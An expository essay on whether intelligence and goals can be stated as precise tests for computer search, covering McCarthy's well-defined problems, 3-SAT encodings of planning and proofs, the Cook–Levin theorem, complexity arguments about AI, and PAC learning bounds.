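# Defining intelligence and goals precisely enough for a computer to search for them

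## What a problem needs before a computer can search for its answer

To search for the answer to a problem, a computer needs a set of candidates and a test. Candidates are possible answers, such as chess moves, proofs, plans, or whole computer programs. The test is a procedure the computer can run on a candidate to decide whether it is a solution, or how good a solution it is. The computer goes through the candidates, exhaustively or by a more efficient method, until one passes the test or scores higher than the rest. Much of computer science is about searching faster, but in artificial intelligence the test is also a problem. People want machines that are intelligent or that bring about outcomes they care about, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate test for either. The disagreement becomes practical if powerful searches come to need little computation, because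 what a person can find with them depends on what tests that person can write.

In 2011 users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, discussed that situation in a thread titled *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* 3-SAT is the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and many experts suspect that none exists. The thread's premise was that readers had one. Some would have used it to settle famous conjectures in mathematics, others to play the stock market. One participant thought that using it for anything short of building a superintelligent AI friendly to humans would waste it, but admitted to "some steps in between that and 3-SAT which I can't specify yet".

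Two other participants disagreed about how much those missing steps matter. One objected that the algorithm would help only with "precisely defined questions", and that nobody has a rigorous notion of intelligence to use in one. The other replied that no definition was necessary, because a machine that could quickly find compact models of its observations, and then quickly find actions leading to a desired outcome, would learn and plan well enough to act like an intelligence. The objector asked how anyone would specify the outcome, and the other answered that they could write whichever property of it interested them as a function. They did not reach agreement, and people still make the objection. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that fears about superintelligent AI rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, whereas the theory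 of computation has a real notion of how hard a problem is.

### McCarthy's well-defined problems

The objector's phrase has an exact counterpart in one of the earliest papers on machine problem solving, written in the summer of 1952 by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy (1956) called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever.

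This definition turns problem solving into running a function backwards. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, and for every procedure a computer can carry out, there is a Turing machine that can do the same. McCarthy numbered the machines and wrote *f*<sub>m</sub>(*n*) for the result that machine number *m* produces from the input *n*. (For some inputs the machine never stops, so there is no result.) Candidates of any kind can serve as inputs, because a number can encode a text, a proof or a program. Solving a problem then means finding an *n* for which *f*<sub>m</sub>(*n*) = *r*, given a machine *m* and a wanted result *r*. For example, if the machine multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and the wanted result is 8,051, solving the problem means finding an input that encodes 83 and 97.

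McCarthy showed that a single procedure solves every problem of this kind that has a solution. The procedure alternates between candidates, because testing them one at a time would get stuck if the machine never stopped on one of them. It might run the test for one step on candidate 0, then for two steps on each of candidates 0 and 1, then for three steps on each of candidates 0, 1 and 2, and so on. If candidate 500 is a solution and the test needs 10,000 steps to confirm it, the search will find this out by round 10,000. If there is no solution, the search runs forever. No general improvement can prevent this, since no Turing machine can decide, for every *m* and *r*, whether a solution exists. Someone who has run the search for a year without success therefore cannot tell, in general, whether it will ever find one.

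The procedure is also hopelessly slow. McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays in some order, and much of his paper discusses possible improvements. For example, a machine could try out rules for computing an answer from the problem's data, starting with simple rules, and test each rule on easier problems before spending much time on the hard one. McCarthy wanted such trials because the plain enumerations have "no concept of partial success". A test that only accepts or rejects candidates doesn't show whether a search is close. He also noted that a property of the solution helps most when it lets the machine generate only candidates with that property. For instance, a search for an even number is faster if it generates only even numbers than if it generates every whole number and discards the odd ones.

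McCarthy (1982), in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, recalled that "Even at the time the idea didn't seem promising." The methods worked backwards from the test alone and used no facts, whether common sense or specific to the subject. He had spent most of his time in 1952 on methods that did use facts, but he could not yet make them definite enough, so he explored the narrower problem. His criticism applies to the search methods, not to the definition of a well-defined problem. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would remove much of that criticism, because it would search efficiently with no knowledge beyond the conditions it receives.

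### What a fast 3-SAT algorithm could search

McCarthy's definition doesn't limit how long a test may take or how large a candidate may be, but anyone who wants an answer from a real machine needs both limits. In *What is intelligence?* (2011), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made resource limits part of the definition of intelligence, which he called "The ability to solve problems using limited resources". He argued that many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

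Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, uses the name NP for the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given a solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. 3-SAT is in NP. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether given values satisfy a long list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false". Finding values that satisfy them can take much longer. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Existing programs use far better methods and solve many large practical instances, including some that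 engineers use to prove railway systems safe, but nobody has a program that is fast on every instance.

3-SAT matters because every problem in NP can be reduced to it. A reduction is a mechanical translation of one problem into another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Scott Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* explains NP-complete problems as re-encodings of one another, so a fast algorithm for any one of them gives fast algorithms for all. A solver for 3-SAT could therefore also plan delivery routes and find short proofs, once someone had stated the task as a test and translated the test into conditions.

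The solver's assumed speed also needs to be stated. A mathematical proof that a "quick" algorithm exists might be useless in practice, because the fixed exponent in its running time could be astronomically large. A January 2016 post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, under the heading *P =? NP*, proposed the same game but specified a one-megabyte program that handles a problem of size *n* in about 2*n* plus a million operations. Its writer was willing to bet that such a program would soon lead to science-fiction AI on personal computers, and expected it to solve most mathematical problems "just by formalizing them precisely". The bet is only an opinion, but the claim about mathematics has a firmer basis because mathematicians already have a test for proofs.

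Even there, the question has to include the limits of the search. Participants in the 2011 thread at first disagreed about whether a 3-SAT solver could be used to find proofs. The question "does this statement have a proof?" sets no limit on the proof's length, and no computable bound covers all provable statements. A solver can handle the question "does it have a proof shorter than this many symbols?" if the permitted length is manageable. One participant was content with that limit, because he was not interested in finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers, if it had none within 10,000 pages. The bound also fixes the defect in McCarthy's exhaustive procedure. Only finitely many texts are shorter than a given length, so a search through them can end with "no", although that answer rules out only proofs below that length.

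Several people in the thread called the imagined algorithm an oracle. A *Quanta Magazine* article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* describes an oracle in complexity theory as a sealed device that answers at once and whose workings are hidden. A solver, by contrast, is an ordinary program that its owner can inspect, copy and build into other programs. Oracles can also be arbitrarily powerful in theory. An oracle for the halting problem would determine whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do in general. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson contrasts such an oracle with a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that people can check. A 3-SAT solver is like the genie because its "yes" comes with values that anyone can check against the conditions.

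### Problems with no definite test

McCarthy acknowledged in Remark 6 of his paper that "not every worthwhile problem is well-defined" in his sense. He meant problems with more or less satisfactory answers, where nobody can decide whether a better one could be found in a reasonable time. For example, an architect can design a house that the client accepts, but has no way to determine whether another month's work would improve the plan.

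Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, took up such cases seventeen years later and did not accept McCarthy's dividing line. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed features that make a problem well structured and said that a problem may have some or all of them. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it. The second is a representation in which the solver can describe both the starting point and the goal. He said these criteria depend partly on the solver's power. Choosing a move in chess may count as well structured while playing a whole game does not, although the rules are the same. Simon called the boundary "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization" and saw no reason to suppose that AI would need new kinds of technique to cross it.

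On this view, a client who wants a house has no definite criterion at the outset but acquires criteria as the architect settles the site, the budget and the rooms. Each smaller task can have a test even though the whole commission never had one. Later comparisons between people solving number puzzles and people working on design problems found substantial differences between the two, which counts against treating the distinction as merely a matter of degree. But Simon's main point is compatible with McCarthy's. Simon was describing a solver that keeps gathering information while it works, whereas a 3-SAT solver receives a finished list of conditions, which leaves out whatever the client meant to decide later. People could still use a 3-SAT solver on an ill-structured problem by posing one definite question after another, but they would have to do the rest of the work themselves.

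### Telling a missing test from a slow one

A computer may be unable to solve a problem because nobody has written a test for the answer, because the computation takes too long, or because the test measures the wrong thing. People often confuse these failures, but a faster solver can help only with the second.

To tell a missing test from a slow one, we can ask whether we could write the program if computing power were unlimited. Some AI safety researchers call this unbounded analysis. The history of computer chess shows how the question helps. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton then on show. He correctly argued that a human operator must be hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's proposed calculating machine, because each step follows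 necessarily from the one before. Since no chess move follows necessarily from the last, he concluded that only a mind could choose one.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950 how a machine could play perfect chess. It would follow every legal move, every legal reply, and so on until each line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Working back from those endings, it would mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. All remaining positions are draws. The procedure eventually ends because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish it in practice, and IBM's Deep Blue needed several further ideas to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. Shannon had a program but no computer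 fast enough to run it, while Poe had no program, so even an infinitely fast computer would not have helped him.

A design can easily seem to pass this check when it does not. Suppose a programmer in the 1940s had written software to display the board and accept moves, but had left the choice of move to a component that returns the "ideal goodness" of each one. The design would look complete, and a Greek letter for goodness would make it look mathematical. The programmer would discover the gap only when trying to write that component. A program that ranks plans by how good the outcome is, or other programs by how intelligent they are, has the same gap unless those words are defined as something a computer can calculate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, is the best-known attempt to fill the gap for intelligence. The 2011 thread has a simpler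 example of an unfilled gap. One participant pointed out that mathematicians not only look for proofs within a given set of axioms but also choose new axioms, and said that he would love to have a computer choose them but did not know how.

A 3-SAT solver can speed up a search that is slow because there are many candidates, provided each one is quick to check. It does not help with perfect chess, where checking a candidate is itself too slow. To show that an opening move wins, one has to deal with every reply the opponent could make, then every reply to each answer, and nobody knows of a short proof that would settle the matter.

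Shannon also described how a machine with realistic speed could play chess imperfectly, by looking a limited number of moves ahead and then judging the position by, for instance, the balance of pieces. That balance is quick to compute, but it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the player wants, and a player can be ahead in pieces and about to lose. A similar problem can arise in a search for a program that reproduces some data. If there are few data, a program that stores them in a table may pass the test, although the person searching wanted the rule behind them.

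Unbounded analysis does not expose such mistakes, because a program that maximises the wrong score is as easy to write as one that maximises the right score. Another LessWrong discussion, *Asking Precise Questions*, considered a hypothetical tool that could satisfy any well-defined test condition. One participant proposed to write the most comprehensive scoring system for quality of life that he could, then ask the tool for the steps that would maximise his score over his lifetime. A second participant objected that he would have to describe himself and all his possible actions precisely. The reply was that the tool would handle this, leaving only one item on the objector's list: "choosing a set of quality-of-life measures whose blind optimization is good". More computing power does not make that choice easier, and it makes a bad choice more harmful, because a stronger search is more likely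 to find plans that score well for reasons the test's designer never considered.

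## Turning a precise goal into a 3-SAT formula

A 3-SAT solver accepts only a list of conditions on true/false variables, so users have to write their goal in that form. A small planning problem shows how this works. Two lamps, A and B, are initially off, and each has its own switch that toggles it. A person may press at most one switch at each step, and both lamps must be on after two steps.

Ten variables are enough to describe any attempt. The variables *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> record whether lamp A is on at the start, after step 1 and after step 2, and *b*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> do the same for lamp B. The variables *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> record whether the person presses A's switch in step 1 and in step 2, and *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> do the same for B's switch. Computer scientists call each condition a clause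 and the whole list a formula. In the clauses below, ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

| Rule | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps start off | ¬*a*<sub>0</sub>; ¬*b*<sub>0</sub> | 2 |
| Both lamps are on after two steps | *a*<sub>2</sub>; *b*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| At most one press per step | ¬*p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*q*<sub>1</sub>; ¬*p*<sub>2</sub> ∨ ¬*q*<sub>2</sub> | 2 |
| A lamp changes exactly when someone presses its switch | For lamp A in step 1: *a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ *p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*a*<sub>1</sub>; ¬*a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ *p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *a*<sub>1</sub>; *a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ ¬*p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *a*<sub>1</sub>; ¬*a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ ¬*p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*a*<sub>1</sub>. The same four for lamp B in step 1 and for each lamp in step 2 | 16 |

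Three variables describe what happens to lamp A in step 1: whether it was on before, whether its switch was pressed, and whether it is on afterwards. Their values can combine in eight ways, four of which break the toggling rule. A clause with three variables rules out exactly one combination, so the toggling rule takes four clauses. For example, *a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ *p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*a*<sub>1</sub> fails only if the lamp was off, nobody pressed its switch, and the lamp is on afterwards.

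Of the 1,024 ways to assign true or false to the ten variables, only two satisfy all 22 clauses. In one of these, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are true and the other five variables are false. Only the presses matter for the plan, which is to press A's switch in step 1 and B's switch in step 2. The other solution has the presses in the opposite order.

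If only one step is allowed, the formula has 6 variables and 13 clauses, and it has no solution. Lamp A is off at the start and must be on at the end, so the toggling clauses force *p*<sub>1</sub> to be true. The same reasoning for lamp B forces *q*<sub>1</sub> to be true, but the clause ¬*p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*q*<sub>1</sub> forbids both from being true. A solver that proves the formula has no solution therefore proves that no one-step plan exists.

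That answer depends on every clause being there. If the person writing the one-step formula forgets *a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ *p*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*a*<sub>1</sub>, the remaining 12 clauses do have a solution, in which B's switch is pressed and lamp A comes on by itself. Real lamps don't do this, but the solver works only from the clauses. Planning researchers call the rules about what stays the same frame axioms. In his lecture slides, Weld, a computer scientist who has worked on such translations, distinguishes two ways of writing them. One lists, for every action, the facts that it leaves unchanged. The other requires that whenever a fact changes, some action capable of changing it took place.

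### From plans to any bounded test

*Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) traces this use of satisfiability to a 1992 paper by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman. Earlier researchers had treated planning as logical deduction or as a specialised search problem. Kautz and Selman proposed writing a formula that has a solution exactly when a plan of a given length exists, then trying different lengths. The idea attracted little interest until 1996, when they showed that it could compete with the best planners of the time. *Automatic SAT-compilation of planning problems* (Ernst, Millstein and Weld, 1997) described a compiler that could automatically produce eight major kinds of encoding from a description of a planning problem, though a person still has to describe the starting state, the actions and the goal.

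The limit on the number of steps keeps the formula small. In the lamp problem, each additional step adds four variables and nine clauses, so a version with 100 steps has 402 variables and 904 clauses. Some planning problems have short descriptions but only very long solutions. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, takes at least 1,073,741,823 moves with 30 discs, and the formula would need clauses for each move. Without a limit on plan length, planning is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody expects every planning problem to have a compact translation into 3-SAT. Rintanen answers that most classes of planning problem have reasonably short plans, so the method works in practice.

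Stephen Cook had shown two decades earlier, in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), that the same approach works far beyond planning. His construction turns any test that finishes within a bounded number of steps into a formula. Leonid Levin found it independently in the Soviet Union, and textbooks call the result the Cook–Levin theorem. The test runs on a Turing machine, which has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. A table of rules determines what the machine does next from its current state and the symbol under the head.

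Cook's formula describes the machine at every step of its run, as the lamp formula does for the room. It has a variable for each possible symbol in each square at each step, for each possible state at each step, and for each position of the head at each step. Some clauses require that, at each step, the head is at exactly one square, each square holds exactly one symbol, and the machine is in exactly one state. Others fix the starting position, like the clauses that set the lamps' starting state. The update clauses encode the machine's table of rules and correspond to the toggling clauses. A final clause requires the machine to reach an accepting state.

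To search for a candidate, we leave open the variables for the squares where the candidate is written. The solver then has to fill in those squares and the rest of the run so that the machine accepts. (Cook used machines that can have several possible next moves, which is equivalent.) Some clauses have more than three variables, but we can split them by adding a new variable. For instance, *w* ∨ *x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z* becomes (*w* ∨ *x* ∨ *v*) ∧ (¬*v* ∨ *y* ∨ *z*). Whatever the value of *v*, at least one of the original four variables still has to be true.

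The formula's size is polynomial in the number of steps, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number, but it can still be very large. For a test that runs for 1,000 steps on a machine with 3 symbols and 20 states, Cook's formula has about 4 million variables. The rule that the head is never in two places at once takes almost 500 million clauses. Later constructions are much more compact, but they also have to describe the whole run, and a modern processor performs billions of steps per second.

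### Replacing the goal with a vague one

Now suppose the person with the two lamps wants the room to be pleasant, instead of wanting both lamps on. The 20 clauses about the start, the presses and the toggling stay the same, but the two goal clauses, *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, have to go, and it is not clear what should replace them. We could add a new variable *r*, meaning "the room is pleasant", and require it to be true. This formula has 11 variables and 21 clauses, and a solver will find a solution immediately. But no clause connects *r* to the lamps, so the solver can always set *r* to true. The formula therefore has nine solutions, one for every permitted sequence of presses, including pressing nothing.

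The missing clauses would make that connection. Someone could write ¬*r* ∨ *a*<sub>2</sub> and ¬*r* ∨ *b*<sub>2</sub>, so that the room counts as pleasant only if both lamps are on, but this just restates the original goal. A richer formula could include temperature and noise, but the writer would still decide which combinations counted as pleasant, and the solver could not correct a bad decision.

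The same method works when the candidates are programs. Suppose someone wants a program of at most 500 bits that reads the state of the lamps and decides which switch to press, if any. A test could run the program from each of the four possible starting states, allow 1,000 machine steps for each decision, and accept the program if both lamps are on after two decisions every time. Cook's construction turns this test into a formula in which the 500 bits are open variables. A program that always presses the switch of the first lamp that is off would pass, and the solver could find it, or another program that passes, without being given the strategy.

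If the requirement is "the program is intelligent", we can keep the clauses that limit the program's length and those that describe the machine running it. But nobody can write the update clauses for the part of the test that judges the program's behaviour, because those clauses copy a table of rules, and we can't write that table without a procedure for judging intelligence. Like *r*, the final clause, which requires the machine to accept, is easy to write but useless because nothing links it to what the program does.

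A person can use the construction without knowing what a solution looks like, how to find one, or whether one exists. They must supply a test for solutions, which can be complicated as long as someone can program it, and bounds on the candidate's size and the running time. If they don't know the right bound, they can try 1,000 steps, then 2,000, then 4,000, but if there is no solution, this goes on forever, like McCarthy's search. Cook pointed out that removing the bound on the candidate's size turns NP into the much larger class that contains the halting problem.

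Some tests have a definite result but take place outside the computer. For example, a chemist can test whether a compound kills a certain bacterium by putting both in a dish. A formula would need clauses that fix the result for every compound in the search before anyone has run the experiments. The chemist could write a model of the chemistry and search for compounds that work in the model, which helps to the extent that the model is accurate. Or the chemist could test the compounds the solver finds one at a time and add a clause to exclude each failure. Unless each failure also excludes many similar compounds, this is trial and error, and the solver's speed hardly matters because the experiments take most of the time. Even the lamp formula assumes that the switches always work. If they sometimes failed, a plan would have to account for many possible outcomes, which is a harder kind of problem.

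### Searching for proofs

Finding a proof of limited length is a large and valuable goal in mathematics that can be turned into a 3-SAT formula. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it quickly.

In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) asked how hard this search has to be. He considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of length *n*, counted in symbols. He wrote *φ*(*n*) for the most steps the machine needs for any formula, and asked how fast *φ*(*n*) must grow for the best possible machine. If it grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*<sup>2</sup>, he thought the consequences would be "of the greatest importance", because a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. The mathematician could choose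 *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem any longer.

Trying all texts of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50 means going through about 10<sup>1,699</sup> candidates. Growth in proportion to *n*<sup>2</sup> would reduce this to some multiple of a million steps. Gödel considered such a reduction quite possible, because he knew of no argument against it and had seen equally large savings in other finite problems. He wondered about testing whether a number is prime, and in 2002 three computer scientists did find an algorithm for this that is fast in the sense of complexity theory. For proofs, nobody has found one. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that the letter, which came to light around 1989, can be seen as the first formulation of the P = NP question. (P is the class of problems that a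 computer can solve quickly, so the question is whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way to find them.)

Some mathematical questions translate directly into 3-SAT, including one settled in 2016. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, discuss it as one of three cases in which AI methods, broadly understood, settled or advanced an open question. The question was whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> = *z*<sup>2</sup> all have the same colour. Each number gets a variable that is true for red, and each such triple gets two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, one clause requires at least one of them to be red and the other requires at least one to be blue. A SAT solver found that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not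 for those up to 7,825, so there is no such colouring of all the positive whole numbers.

Dean and Naibo consider these successes compatible with their view that discovering proofs will remain inherently difficult for any computer. They describe all three as brute-force search applied to statements of a logically simple form, whereas the general problem has no bound on the length of the proof. A fast 3-SAT algorithm would weaken their case where the difficulty comes from the number of possible proofs of manageable length, but not where it comes from the lack of a bound.

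The 2011 thread *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?* contains an argument that no computable limit on proof length is enough to cover every provable statement. Choose any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. For some *n*, there is a statement of *n* symbols asserting that it has no proof shorter than *f*(*n*) symbols in a given system of axioms. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the system could disprove it by exhibiting the proof, so the system would contradict itself. The statement is therefore true if the system is consistent. It can be proved by checking every shorter text, but this proof is longer than *f*(*n*) symbols.

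The participant who gave this argument added that the same statement has a short proof if mathematicians also accept the axiom that ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, is consistent. The argument in the previous paragraph then becomes a proof. A search that finds no proof within 10,000 pages may therefore succeed quickly from different axioms, so the choice of axioms matters even to someone who only cares about short proofs.

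Gödel had already excluded the choice of axioms from the machine's work, in a footnote to his claim about replacing the mathematician's work that reads "except for the setting up of axioms". If the solver could choose the axioms along with the proof, it could return the conjecture itself as an axiom, followed by a one-line proof. Forbidding this would not help much, because the solver could choose an axiom that implies the conjecture in two lines. We could require that the new axioms lead to no contradiction within a million symbols, but plenty of false or pointless axioms would pass. Mathematicians accept axioms because they find them plausible or because they lead to a fruitful theory, and nobody has turned those reasons into a test that a program could run.

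### Why "AI-complete" is not a complexity class

AI researchers sometimes call a task AI-complete if they believe that solving it requires general intelligence. Common examples are understanding language and coping with unexpected events. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete". A method for solving one NP-complete problem can provably be used to solve them all, because there are reductions between these exactly defined problems. The analogy suggests that the same is true of AI-complete tasks, but "Understand this conversation" has no exact definition, so no one can construct a reduction from it.

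Machine translation used to be listed as an AI-complete task, but specialised programs became good at it without giving anyone a mechanical way to obtain a program that could drive a car. In 2007, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir proposed a complexity theory for AI tasks that lets a computer call on a human for help and counts the work of each separately. The theory can express how much of a task is left to the human, but it doesn't define what the human contributes, so it provides no clauses for a solver. The term "AI-complete" is useful as an informal warning that a task is probably harder than it looks, but a 3-SAT solver can't use it.

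### Does NP-hardness rule out AI?

Some people make the opposite mistake and use complexity theory to argue that AI can never become very powerful. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument in order to reject it. According to this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so any agent can solve only small instances. A much better machine would therefore solve only slightly larger ones and gain only slightly from doing so.

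The premise about NP-hard tasks rests on a confusion between a general problem and its instances. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, NP-hardness means that no algorithm solves arbitrary instances in polynomial time (if P and NP are different). A particular instance may still have some regularity that makes it easy. For example, the lamp formula is an instance of an NP-complete problem, but it is easy to solve by hand.

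In practice, people also accept answers that are slightly worse than the best. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but according to Gwern, by 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 of the world's cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The planning researchers of the 1990s solved many of their translated formulas with programs that searched partly at random, which could miss a solution but often found one quickly. Sometimes people can change the task, as when a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. None of these methods depends on P being equal to NP. If the two are different, the resulting limit probably applies to human brains as much as to computers, so it cannot explain why machines should fail where people succeed.

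Complexity theory is still relevant despite these replies. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* defended it as a decent guide to which tasks are hard, especially when applied to finding approximate answers in average cases. Breaking encryption, for example, stays hard by this standard, because cryptographers deliberately choose problems whose typical instances are hard, and an almost correct key is useless. People disagree about how common such cases are. Aaronson (2019) reports in *NP-complete Problems and Physics* that for every practical person who finds it obvious that P ≠ NP "in real life", he meets another who finds the opposite obvious, partly because SAT solvers work so well.

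A more specific version of the argument concerns learning. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a particular three-unit neural network can fit a given set of labelled examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) concludes only that the existence of suitable settings for a network does not guarantee that a training procedure will find them. Since this is a worst-case result, it does not show that the networks people want to train are hard to train.

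Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a feasible amount of time. In their problem, a computer is given pairs of situations and human behaviours and must find a program of limited length that predicts suitable behaviour noticeably better than chance. Their proof reduces another learning problem, known to be hard, to this one. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof allows the pairs to come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, including artificial ones with no resemblance to human behaviour. The same reasoning would show that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, although this is easy to learn.

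I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof, though he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The objection does not affect Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which bases its case against artificial general intelligence on the behaviour of complex systems, not on NP-hardness. By Guerzhoy's account, a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", because a mathematical reduction requires both of its problems to be defined. Without that definition, nobody can write the missing clauses and give the task to a 3-SAT solver, or prove that the solver would take too long.

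## Asking a solver to learn and plan without defining intelligence

Nobody can write the clauses for "this program is intelligent", but the owner of a fast 3-SAT solver may not need them. In *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, the participant who thought a definition unnecessary did not want to ask the solver for an intelligent program. The proposal was to build the solver into a machine, which would use it again and again for two searches:

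- Query 1 (learning): find a program of at most *N* bits that reproduces the observations so far, within *K* steps and with an error of at most *ε*.
- Query 2 (planning): find actions that, according to that program, bring about outcome *A* with probability at least *p*.

According to the proposal, a machine that could run both searches quickly would learn physics and human psychology from what it observed, then work out how to achieve whatever goal its owner had chosen, such as making more paperclips. The owner would not have to specify the AI's behaviour for every pair of input and output, as the objector supposed at one point.

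A stronger argument for this view than the thread's is that people need a definition of intelligence only to test candidates for it, and neither query does that. The learning query tests models against the observations, so nobody has to say in advance what a good theory of the weather looks like. The planning query tests whether a plan leads to *A*. Similarly, Deep Blue's engineers needed rules for who had won a game, but no definition of chess talent. Suppose the machine lacks an ability we count as part of intelligence, such as working out what other people believe. If the lack matters, the machine will predict people wrongly, and those errors will count against its current program when it next runs the learning query. If the lack never affects a prediction or a plan, it makes no difference to what the machine can achieve.

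This argument requires that the solver can answer both queries and that a program which fits past observations also predicts new ones.

### Finding a program that fits the observations

The learning query is in NP as long as *N*, *K* and the number of observations are manageable. To test a candidate string of *N* bits, a computer runs it as a program for up to *K* steps on each observation and counts the mismatches. Cook's construction turns this test into a formula. Each observation has its own copy of the clauses that describe the machine's run, but all the copies share the *N* variables for the program's bits, which the solver fills in. Finding the shortest program of up to 1,000 bits takes about ten runs of the solver, because each answer halves the range of possible lengths.

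Complexity theorists study a closely related problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys work on questions such as whether some program of at most a given size prints a given string within a given time. Without the time limit, the length of the shortest such program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general. With the limit, a 3-SAT solver can answer the question. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a learner needs the program itself, whereas these problems usually call for only a "yes" or "no", and a method for recognising compressible data does not automatically produce the short program. But someone with a 3-SAT solver can find the program by asking whether a suitable one has 0 as its first bit, fixing that bit according to the answer, and doing the same for each later bit, so a thousand-bit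 program takes a thousand questions.

Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, concluded that learning would become easy if P = NP, because "we simply find the smallest program consistent with the data". He assumed the algorithms would be quick in practice, and expected near-perfect vision, language comprehension and translation to follow, along with much better predictions of weather and earthquakes. Finding the smallest program would be easy, for the reasons just given, but it is a separate claim that this program would also predict well.

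### How many observations are enough

The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, supports the second claim. Suppose a fixed rule gives every situation a yes-or-no label, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. The learner receives *m* labelled examples, drawn independently from one source, and looks for a program that fits all of them. Let *ε* be the share of mistakes we are willing to accept on new examples from the same source, and *δ* the risk we accept that an unlucky sample leads to a program that exceeds that share.

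Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a share *ε* of new examples. A bad program fits one random example with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so it fits all *m* of them with probability less than (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. If *H* is the set of candidate programs and |*H*| is their number, there are at most |*H*| bad ones. The probability that any of them fits all the examples is therefore at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. To make this no greater than *δ*, it is enough to have

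*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

There are 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs of 1,000 bits, so ln|*H*| is about 693.1. With *ε* = *δ* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 100 × (693.1 + 4.6), or about 69,800. With 69,800 independent examples, there is at least a 99% chance that every 1,000-bit program that fits them all is right on at least 99% of new examples.

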